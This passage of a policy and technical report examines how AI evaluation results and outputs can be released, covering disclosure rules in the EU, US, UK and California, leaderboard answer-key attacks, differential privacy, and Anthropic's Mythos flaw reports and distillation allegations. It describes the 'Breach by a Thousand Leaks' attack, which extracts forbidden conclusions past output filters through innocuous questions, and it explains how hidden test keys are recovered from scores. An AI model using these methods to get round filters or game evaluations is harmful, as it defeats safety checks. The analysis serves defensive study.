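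Developers who sign the EU Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples may be too few to reveal a problem. If the institute in the invented cyber test handed over five random transcripts out of its 250, the Office would have about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the 15 in which M took the flag from a misplaced file.

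Signatories publish only a summary of the report they give the Office, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The summary includes high-level results and a description of the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

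Under SB 53, developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, which someone could later use to check whether the redactions were justified. The law does not give outside evaluators a right to test models.

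| Regime | Who gets access before release | Who sees transcripts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, CAISI until June 2026 | CAISI and experts from other agencies, if the developer agrees | Government testers | CAISI's reports on some models |
| US, under the June 2026 order | The government for up to 30 days, then trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Not specified; developers and researchers may get assessments "as appropriate" | Only what the government or the developer chooses to disclose |
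| UK | AISI, if the developer agrees | AISI's testers | AISI's reports on some models, and its findings in developers' reports |
| EU | Outside evaluators with "appropriate" access under the Code; the AI Office can also demand access | The AI Office gets at least five samples per relevant evaluation | The developer's summary, with removals |
| California | Nobody by right | Nobody by right | The developer's summaries and results, with redactions explained |

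### How much secrecy does security require?

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the arrangement but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Some tasks may also rely on flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Keeping the threshold secret also helps, because a developer who knew it exactly could tune a model to score just below it. Publishing a list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for a model that isn't yet on sale.

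None of this explains why the rest of the framework has to be secret. A coalition of 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the president on 9 September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have to withhold parts of the framework, but asks for its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". It argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source labs, and that Congress needs to see them while it writes its own rules.

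The two sides may disagree only about what "standards" means. If the word includes the numerical threshold, the government has a reason to refuse to publish it. That reason doesn't cover the rules on how a developer applies, who may see its model, how long the review can take and whether the developer can challenge a decision, because knowing them wouldn't help anyone attack a network. The complaint about small labs is harder to judge. The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, but a small company can't tell whether it should ask without first approaching an intelligence agency.

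The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, worries more about mistakes. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside body checks for errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers they would assess. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a company could see whether it qualified without the government naming those already chosen.

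This proposal addresses the security concerns well, because the assessors could find a broken test without publishing any tasks. The extra step would take time, though the Federation thinks the delay would be manageable. A more serious weakness is that these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of developers.

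Critics also compare AI with products the government tests in public. The Associated Press points to cars, for which federal researchers share crash-test data. The comparison is imperfect, because a transcript of a successful cyberattack may help someone repeat it, while a crash-test film doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But a buyer can learn from a car's safety rating without seeing the film, and a government could publish something similar for M.

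### Output-only release and no release

A developer that gets the NSA's assessment of its model receives an output-only release. The public also receives one when AISI reports that a model completed an attack in 3 of 10 attempts. When the government publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether the NSA tested a model and found it harmless, found it dangerous, or never tested it.

Announcing even a bare verdict is much better than announcing nothing, because later events can contradict it. If the NSA announced that M was below the threshold and M then broke into a power company without help, people would know that something was wrong with the test or the threshold. If the NSA had announced nothing, only insiders would know there was a mistake to learn from.

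A useful half-page notice about M would give the verdict, the basic facts about the test that are safe to publish, and whether anyone outside the NSA had checked the work. Attackers would learn that the government considered M capable, but developers often advertise their models' capabilities themselves. If timing were a concern, the NSA could wait until the trusted partners had finished their repairs. It could also commit to the threshold by publishing a hash, then reveal the number years later.

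## How much can a limited stream of outputs reveal in principle?

If the NSA announced only whether M was above or below its threshold, attackers would learn at most one bit. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits, so a verdict of "crossed", "not crossed" or "inconclusive" carries at most 1.6 bits, and a score out of 250 at most 8. The real figure is often lower because readers can partly predict the verdict. If they were already 90% sure that M would be above the threshold, the announcement would give them only about half a bit on average.

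These limits hold however clever the recipient is, which makes them useful to anyone who releases metered outputs. But they restrict only the amount of information, whatever it is about, and sometimes an attacker needs only a few bits.

### Copying the weights and learning a skill

Suppose M's developer lets an outside team collect 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each. If M picks each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 (2¹⁷), a token carries at most 17 bits, so the 20 million tokens carry at most 340 million bits, or 42.5 megabytes. A trillion weights of 8 bits each take up a terabyte, about 23,500 times as much as the answers can carry. The team couldn't copy the weights from these answers even if someone had rigged M to encode its weights in them.

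The limit depends on what the interface returns. At AL2, evaluators also see log-probabilities. If the interface returned these as 32-bit numbers for 20 candidate tokens at each step, it would add 640 bits per output token, or 1.6 gigabytes in total. That is nearly 40 times as much data as the text, but still far less than the size of the weights.

By the same count, a single skill has little protection, because it is a small part of what M's weights hold. The recipient may also have most of the skill already. A chemist who has 20 candidate procedures for making a toxin, and knows that exactly one of them works, needs only log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, to find out which. In distillation, too, the model that developers train on another model's outputs has usually learned a great deal already. And at roughly three words to every four tokens, 42.5 megabytes comes to 15 million words, or about 150 long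 books.

Capping the volume of outputs therefore protects well against someone who wants to steal the model, but poorly against someone who lacks only the last step of a dangerous project.

### Working out a hidden test from its scores

Evaluators who keep a test hidden often still report scores on it. Anyone who can submit answers repeatedly can use those scores to work out the answer key.

Take a test of four yes-or-no questions whose answers are yes, no, no, yes. An attacker first answers yes to everything and scores 2. She then changes only her first answer, and her score falls to 1, so the right answer was yes. She changes it back and changes only the second. Her score rises to 3, so the right answer was no. After five submissions she has the whole key. On a test with n questions, this takes n + 1 submissions. (She can skip the last one, because her first score tells her how many yes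 answers there are.)

Counting bits puts a limit on how much a cleverer attacker could improve on the simple method, which takes 601 submissions. The key to a 600-question test can hold 600 bits, and an exact score reveals at most log₂(601), or about 9.2 bits, so no attacker can be sure of recovering the key in fewer than 65 submissions.

Rounding the scores slows the attacker only slightly. If the evaluator rounds to whole percentages, each of the 600 answers is worth only a sixth of a percentage point, so changing one usually doesn't change the published score. But the attacker can keep changing answers until the score moves. Her submission is then at the edge between two percentages, where a single answer can change the score, and she can resume testing one question at a time. Finding the edge usually takes only a dozen or so extra submissions.

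*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses an attack that works with much coarser rounding. On a test of n questions, the attacker submits k sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote on each question. The kept sheets agree with the key slightly more often than chance, by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the vote combines these small advantages. This raises the attacker's score above 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n). The attack works as long as the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is about 4 percentage points on a 600-question test.

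*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a version of this attack on a test with 1,000 questions. The score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. By the same arithmetic, 200 random answer sheets would raise the score on a 600-question test to about 68%.

The attacker's higher score doesn't reflect any gain in ability. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker's final submission did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

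Few developers would want an inflated score on a dangerous-capability test, so the leaked answer key is the bigger worry in these tests. A list of yeses and noes is useless without the questions, but a developer whose API receives the questions could have both.

Scores can also leak a test gradually when nobody is attacking it. ARC Prize runs a competition in which AI systems solve abstract visual puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. Each score carries at most 6.7 bits, so together they could reveal at most about 67,000 bits. The actual amount was probably far smaller, because a team that changes many things at once can't tell which of them raised its score. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the danger that systems become tuned to the quirks of those 100 tasks. Both reports treat this as a risk, but neither measures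 how much it happened.

The organisers responded by splitting the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one set of 120 for interim scores and another 120 for the final ranking. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, also withholds a separate set of answers until the end. Using separate sets protects the final result, but the interim scores still leak information about the interim set.

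### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a mechanism to protect the interim scores too. The evaluator chooses a step size, η, and does the following for each participant:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden test.
2. If the score beats the last published one by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

If η is 5 percentage points and a participant's submissions score 52%, 54%, 57% and 41%, the published scores are 50%, 50%, 55% and 55%.

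An attacker can still learn something from submissions that score near the edge of a step, but she can cross each step only once, and there are only about 1/η steps between 0 and 100%. Blum and Hardt use this to limit how much the evaluator can reveal. A record of when each new score appeared and what it was captures everything published over k submissions, and it takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. With 5-point steps and 1,000 submissions, that is 358 bits, compared with about 9,200 for exact scores, and it is too few to reveal a random 600-answer key in full.

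The same count limits how far a published score can drift from the truth. Blum and Hardt define the error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published score and the true accuracy of the participant's best submission so far. True accuracy here means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. With a well-chosen η, the error is very likely to be at most of the order of

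(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, extra submissions hardly help the attacker. If the evaluator publishes every score with ordinary rounding, the random-sheet attack makes the error grow with √(k/n) instead.

No mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even when participants don't adapt to their scores. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, came closer to this limit with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4. He also showed that any further improvement would mean progress on a more general problem, on which researchers had made little progress for years.

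Because the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, a precise guarantee requires many of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng estimates that an evaluator needs 1,000 questions for a precision of 10 points and a million for a precision of 1 point. On that basis, DualChem's 600 questions give a precision of about 12 points, so two models would have to score more than 24 points apart for a reader to be confident which was better. DualChem found only a 17-point gap between its typical and best models. The 20 production questions in the toxin test would give a precision of 37 points, which is too coarse to be useful. These figures are guarantees against a determined attacker. The ordinary margin of error, which applies when nobody is probing the test, is much smaller.

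Another drawback for capability testing is that the Ladder never publishes a drop in score. If M's developer tried to remove M's knowledge of toxins and asked the institute to retest M, the published score would stay the same however well the removal had worked.

Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result is stronger evidence that the Ladder preserves rankings in an ordinary contest than that it prevents overfitting. Zheng later found a way to attack this version.

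### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

An evaluator could add random errors to the scores instead of rounding them. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim showed that small errors don't protect a secret when there are many answers.

*Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) restates an earlier result about a database of n records, each a 0 or a 1. Suppose someone can ask how many 1s there are in any subset of the records, and each answer may be wrong by up to E. By asking about every subset, that person can rebuild the database with at most 4E records wrong.

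In the proof, she picks any candidate database that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, since the true database fits. For the subset of records that are 1 in the true database but 0 in her candidate, the true count is the size of the subset and the candidate's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the subset has at most 2E records. The same argument applies to the records that are 0 in the true database and 1 in the candidate, so the candidate has at most 4E errors in total.

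An answer key is this kind of database, and a score is the number of submitted answers that match it. Even if an evaluator shifted every score on a 600-question test by up to 10 questions, an attacker with unlimited submissions could recover at least 560 of the answers.

Nobody could ask about all 2⁶⁰⁰ subsets of 600 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also proved a more practical version, now known as the database reconstruction theorem. If the errors are well below √n, far fewer random queries are enough to recover nearly every record. For 600 questions, √n is about 24 questions, or 4 percentage points, the same precision at which the random-sheet attack works.

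Such attacks also work in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes one on Diffix, a real system that added noise to its answers to questions about private data. In further experiments on a simulated system, an ordinary laptop solved each reconstruction problem in under four seconds.

Even given the theorem, a published statistic need not reveal the data behind it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same set of outputs. When the institute reports that M got 8 of its 20 production questions right, 125,970 patterns of right and wrong answers fit that score. The danger comes from publishing many overlapping figures. The institute can safely publish scores for its three groups of toxin questions, but if it added breakdowns by author, difficulty, length and subtopic, readers could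 combine them to narrow down which questions M had answered correctly.

### Keeping a privacy budget

Adding noise works if the amount of noise grows with the number of answers released. Differential privacy is a mathematical framework for deciding how much to add. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. In a hidden test, a record can be one answer in the key. If ε is 0.01, the probability of any published score changes by at most about 1% depending on whether the right answer to question 17 is yes or no, so an attacker learns almost nothing about that answer from the score.

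The losses accumulate as the evaluator releases more scores. The factors multiply, so k releases at ε each can cost up to kε in total. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) also gives a tighter rule for anyone willing to accept a small probability, δ′, that the guarantee fails. The total is then at most

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

When ε is small, this grows more like the square root of k than like k itself.

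| Scores released, each at ε = 0.01 | Total by simple addition | Total by the tighter rule, with δ′ of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 (a factor of 2.7) | 0.54 (a factor of 1.7) |
| 10,000 | 100 (no meaningful protection) | 6.3 (a factor of about 520) |

ARC Prize's competitors had received 10,000 scores, and after that many, even the tighter rule guarantees very little. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) works out the exact total privacy loss for repeated releases with the same guarantee, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes many later refinements. These results reduce how much the total is overestimated, but it still grows with more releases.

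*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the permitted total to a budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one part a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others. A standard way to achieve ε = 0.01 is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 100 questions. This would shift the score by an average of 17 percentage points on a 600-question test, but by less than 0.2 points on a 60,000-question test. Differential privacy therefore suits a census much better than a small set of expert questions.

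The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else the recipient knows, and even if she chooses each query after seeing the last answer. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) used the second property to keep hidden data reliable when analysts reuse it, and Blum and Hardt credit that work with inspiring the Ladder. But differential privacy protects individual records and isn't meant to hide a conclusion that many records support, such as how to carry out a dangerous procedure.

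### When harmless answers add up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) apply similar ideas to a language model's answers in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Most tests of safeguards check whether a model can be made to produce a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues think these tests miss recipients who can infer what they want from permitted answers.

They call their measure impermissible information leakage. It compares how strongly the recipient believes the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after she sees the model's outputs:

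leakage = p(after) × log(p(after)/p(before))

If someone goes from 10% to 90% sure of the right answer, the leakage is 2.9 bits, using base-2 logarithms. If she goes from 0.1% to 0.9% sure, her confidence also increases ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.03 bits because she still thinks the right answer is very unlikely.

Measuring leakage against what the recipient already knew isolates what the model added, but it doesn't measure harm. An expert who goes from 80% to 95% sure of an answer receives only 0.24 bits, yet she may be the recipient most able to act on that information.

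Answers that are harmless separately can reveal something dangerous together. Suppose a recipient knows that exactly one of A, B and C is true and thinks they are equally likely. Only A is dangerous to know, and A is the truth. She asks whether B is true and whether C is true. The first "no" raises her belief in A from a third to a half, and the second makes her certain. Neither answer mentions A, so a filter that looks for A in each answer separately would block neither.

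Glukhov and colleagues had a small model ask a larger, filtered model innocuous questions and combine the answers. They used 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP that a filter had classed as unsafe. With Mistral-7B as the small model, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a well-known jailbreak, and the filters raised fewer flags. The difference on chemistry was small enough to be due to chance. With Llama-8B as the small model, the difference was clear in both subjects.

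These were fairly weak models by current standards, and the small model only had to answer multiple-choice questions. An open-ended task with dozens of steps would be harder to piece together. But the experiment shows that a filter can work as designed on most individual answers and still let the conclusion through.

To limit total leakage, Glukhov and colleagues cap the average leakage from a single answer at ε, for the worst question and the worst recipient that the provider considers. They then prove that the total leakage to someone limited to k queries is at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. This term is zero if the truth completely determines each answer.

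The bound seems to need a further condition, because it fails in the example of A, B and C. The extra term is zero there, since the truth determines both answers. Each question has a two-thirds chance of getting a "no" and raising her belief in A to a half, so its average leakage about A is ⅔ × ½ × log₂(1.5), or 0.195 bits. The bound for two questions would then be 0.39 bits, but together they have a one-third chance of making her certain of A, which gives an average leakage of ⅓ × log₂(3), or 0.53 bits. A provider who added up each question's leakage about A could therefore allow too much. The last step of the proof appears to drop the restriction to forbidden conclusions. The bound does hold for ordinary mutual information, which also counts what she learns about B and C.

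The proposed defence is randomised response, adapted from a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The user gets the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. A blank reveals nothing, because its probability doesn't depend on what the answer would have been. A filter that blocks only dangerous answers does leak information, because a refusal gives the user a hint about the answer. The provider sets t to ε divided by the average leakage of the worst unprotected answer, or to 1 if the answers are already safe enough.

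Limiting leakage this way can withhold most useful answers. Suppose the worst answer leaks 0.5 bits on average and the provider wants to leak no more than 1 bit over 100 queries. Even if it were safe to simply add up the leakage from each query, each could leak only 0.01 bits, so t would be 0.01/0.5, or 2%, and an honest user would get a blank 98 times in 100.

A provider could limit the defence to hazardous subjects, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them, which is also the weak point in Wybitul's scheme. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any defence of this kind, an honest user can learn roughly less the closer her question is to a forbidden one. A toxicologist developing an antidote could lose almost all the information she needs, while a historian of chemical weapons might lose little.

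### Where practice breaks the assumptions

To calculate ε, a provider has to know which conclusions are forbidden, what each recipient already believes, and which question would leak the most. This is feasible for a multiple-choice test, where the forbidden answer is one of the options. Nobody has a list of forbidden conclusions for a model on general release. Such a list also couldn't include a route to harm that no expert has thought of, which is one of the things people fear most from very capable models. Glukhov and colleagues tested the attack experimentally but supported the defence only with mathematical arguments.

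The bounds also assume that the provider knows how many queries each recipient has made. Most limits apply to an account, and one person can open several accounts or share answers with friends. In the randomised-response example, 50 people with 100 queries each could pool 5,000 queries. To keep the total at 1 bit, the provider would have to cut t from 2% to 0.04%, or one real answer in 2,500.

The Ladder has the same weakness. Zheng showed that if one participant has M accounts, the bound on the error becomes

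(M log k/n)^(1/3)

so eight accounts double it. With a new account for every submission, the Ladder offers no protection, because each score is the first for that account and the evaluator always publishes it. Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't help either. Zheng describes how someone with two accounts could recover an entire answer key by watching them overtake each other. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each participant. This is more conservative, but it doesn't depend on people having only one account.

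Gated access comes closest to meeting these assumptions. The developer already knows who its evaluators are, logs their queries and binds them to confidentiality, so it can count a whole team's queries against a single budget.

In an output-only release everyone reads the same material, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. But several organizations may publish results about the same model. If the developer, UK AISI and a university each released a modest amount about M's work on the same toxin, each could stay within its own limit while a reader combined all three releases. A similar problem would arise with NIST's held-out tests if developers resubmitted their models often.

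A budget resets only when the secret changes. Evaluators can replace an overused test with new questions, but they can't change the procedure for making a toxin, so every output about it counts towards the total for as long as the procedure works.

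## Where have released outputs passed on the capability, and what limits the loss?

How many outputs someone needs depends on what she wants from them and what she already has. One description of a software flaw may be enough for an attack, while a company that trains its own model on answers from another company's model may collect millions of them.

Most of the recent evidence concerns Anthropic's models. Much of it comes from Anthropic itself or from security companies with products to sell.

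### Flaw reports and patches

Project Glasswing used both gated access and output-only release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners ran Claude Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and sent the maintainers reports of what it found, but not the model.

Sharing reports instead of the model kept the general ability to find flaws with Anthropic. A maintainer can use a report to fix the flaw it describes, but reading it doesn't make them better at finding others. Each report is still hazardous, because anyone who steals it learns about the flaw without needing the model.

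The maintainers mainly lacked time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to its figures in the Openwall (2026) mailing list archive. By 2 November, its disclosure dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from the May total, 967 of those flaws (61%) would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the 967 are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of its early reports unvetted, and it may not know of every patch. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

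Organisations that could use a model themselves seem to have done better. Anthropic reports that its tool for business customers, running the generally available Claude Opus 4.7, helped patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison isn't fair, because those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Still, it suggests that defenders who receive only outputs miss some of the benefit.

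A patch is also an output, and it is available to everyone at once. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maintainer fixed, then attack people who haven't installed the update.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Firefox and Windows flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Anthropic reports that the model used 18 Firefox patches to build 8 working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. It also worked on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, where the source code isn't available. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first proof of concept took 31 minutes. The model finished 8 Windows exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, whereas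 a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices an organisation manages.

So one patch was enough for one exploit, but the recipient also needed a model that few people could use. Anthropic made these measurements itself. In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, the researchers add that earlier models could probably have done the same with enough time and good tools, and that the difference was in speed and volume.

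On 26 March 2026 the FreeBSD project, which makes a free operating system, published an advisory about a flaw that an Anthropic researcher had found with Claude. Three days later the security firm Calif asked Claude to build an exploit for it. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) reports that Claude produced a working exploit the same day, after about four hours of model time. Anthropic hadn't yet announced Mythos Preview, so Calif presumably used an ordinary Claude model. This is the clearest case of a released output leading to an attack tool, but Calif's staff are experts, so it doesn't show what a novice could have done.

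The same flaw report is more useful to someone with a stronger model. The ExploitBench benchmark gives models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anthropic found that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but few got much further. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of control on 16 to 18 of the flaws, compared with one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran the Claude tests but gave the transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who verified the results, so they are better supported than most of Anthropic's other figures. The gap between models means a report that is fairly safe to share today may become dangerous when a better model comes out, if nobody has fixed the flaw by then.

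### What an announcement gives away

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it described several software flaws that maintainers had already patched. Other companies soon tried to find the same flaws with models that anyone could use. Their experiments differ mainly in how much help they gave the model.

The test that gave models the most help came from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the exact function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with an explanation of what the function did. All eight found the flaw. For a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, the prompt also hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved, and only one model worked out the whole problem. Fort later gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function, and three of them reported a flaw in it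 every time. Their earlier successes may therefore have come partly from a tendency to report flaws in any code.

For each flaw, Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file and asked each model eight times to find a vulnerability. A model named the right function as its main finding in one of the 40 attempts for OpenBSD and two of the 40 for FreeBSD. When given only the FreeBSD function, all three flagship models recognised the nature of the flaw. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) concludes that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", which is too strong unless showing a model the right function counts as such a hint.

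A third vendor, Vidoc Security, also told the model which file to examine, but had it divide the file into sections and check each separately. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although the model had missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models always found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the Botan cryptography library, but only partly identified two others. Vidoc does not say how many false alarms the models raised.

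Naming the file that contains a flaw is a large hint. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, so the name of the right one provides about 15 bits of information (log₂ 35,000). Vidoc spent up to $30 per file. At that price, searching every file could cost over $1 million, while someone who had read about the flaw would spend $30.

The hint helps much less when searching costs little. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that ran a very small model over all 35,000 files in 10 hours, as part of a weekend's work that cost under $100. In a separate test on the file with the announced flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly passed the repaired version in 17 of 18. The full scan also found new bugs, and a maintainer confirmed at least one in the same part of FreeBSD.

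But the full scan left hundreds of candidates, and Fort's team closely examined only the best 30 or 40. Fort doesn't show that the announced flaw would have been among them. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outsider, clearbluejar, reran the scanner on about 50 files with two open models, and at first both seemed to miss the flaw. So for someone with a cheap scanner, the announcement mainly saves the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms.

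None of these experiments measures how much of the capability the announcement itself passed on. Measuring that would require two groups of similar teams to search the same unpatched code, after only one group had read the announcement.

The experiments also leave out the announcement's most striking result, because none of the three vendors built an exploit. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for Opus 4.6. An independent review of the public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, which mostly test exploit-building. The review could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search.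 The vendors may therefore have reproduced the part of the capability that was already most widely available.

### Millions of answers as training data

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of a production language model's weights by querying its API. That layer alone isn't enough to reproduce the model's skills. Distillation can pass on skills without any of the weights, but it takes many more outputs.

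In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their models on Claude's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it reported over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The three companies already had large models of their own, and the staff and computers to train them.

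Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the counts, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses and account data, and that other companies corroborated some of this, but it hasn't published the records. Anthropic competes with the three companies, and it argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it already supported.

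Even if the counts are all correct, they measure how much Claude produced, not how much the other models learned. Anthropic claims that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but doesn't measure how much. A researcher could do so by training two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and giving both the same dangerous-capability test.

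The campaigns reportedly targeted general skills such as coding, tool use and reasoning. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* quotes Anthropic as saying that it never trained Mythos Preview specifically for cyberattacks, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a company might gain some of the ability by copying a model's ordinary programming work, without asking for anything a filter would block. Anthropic's report contains no test of whether this happened.

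### Comparing the countermeasures

| Countermeasure | What it slows | Evidence that it works | Cost to honest evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation (publishing totals without details) | Attacks that start from a flaw report or an announcement | Totals don't locate a flaw, but nobody has measured how much they help attackers | They can't check individual findings |
| Rounding | Recovery of answer keys and perhaps of weights, but not attacks that use text | Proofs and simulations, which show only a slight effect on answer keys | Less precise measurements |
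| Delay | Attacks that start from a flaw report, until a patch reveals the flaw | Anthropic's patch counts and exploit tests, with mixed results | Months without a way to verify claims |
| Rate limits | Training on outputs, if each user has one account | Weak: Anthropic's report describes thousands of accounts working together | Fewer attempts and more missed abilities |
| Identity checks | Training on outputs, and misuse of gated models | Anthropic has tightened its checks but published no results | Paperwork, and exclusion of newcomers |
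| Output filters | Direct requests for something dangerous | Developers' own tests; Glukhov and colleagues got conclusions past filters in pieces | Refusals that look like inability |
| Detection across accounts | Training on outputs | Anthropic's unaudited report of three campaigns | Tests that look like distillation |

Delaying publication helps only if defenders use the time to patch flaws and install the updates. Anthropic follows the industry's convention of publishing details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 967 flaws without a known patch suggest that 90 days is often too short. Once a patch is out, waiting 45 days keeps the details from attackers, but they can still study the patch itself, which Mythos Preview could turn into an exploit within hours. At that point, getting users to install updates faster would help more than withholding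 the details.

Delay can also leave defenders uninformed. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else may have found some of these first, and an attacker could also have found them while Anthropic's reports were pending.

Aggregation has a different drawback, which is that readers have to take the figures on trust. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" about Glasswing's figures (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that he apparently advises AISLE, but the complaint is fair. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he adds that readers can't tell whether the showcased examples are representative without the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. Anthropic could publish that rate without revealing where any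 of the flaws are.

Rate limits do the most harm to evaluators for the least protection against distillation. A limit of 500 queries a day per account would have stretched the invented institute's test of M to 100 days. Under the same limit, the 24,000 accounts could together send 12 million queries a day and finish all 16 million exchanges in less than a day and a half. A stricter limit would stop the institute before it stopped the accounts, because they averaged only about 670 exchanges each, enough for three of the institute's 250 attempts.

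Identity checks would make rate limits more useful by making extra accounts harder to get. According to Anthropic, fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, so it strengthened verification for these. Small independent evaluators are likely to get access through the same routes. Security professionals who pass the checks in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can, in return, work without some of the safeguards against cyber misuse.

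Detection across accounts is the safeguard best suited to distillation, because each request looks harmless and only the pattern across requests reveals the campaign. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Detection gave Anthropic a good view of the campaign but didn't prevent MiniMax from collecting millions of answers. It is unknown how many campaigns Anthropic has missed.

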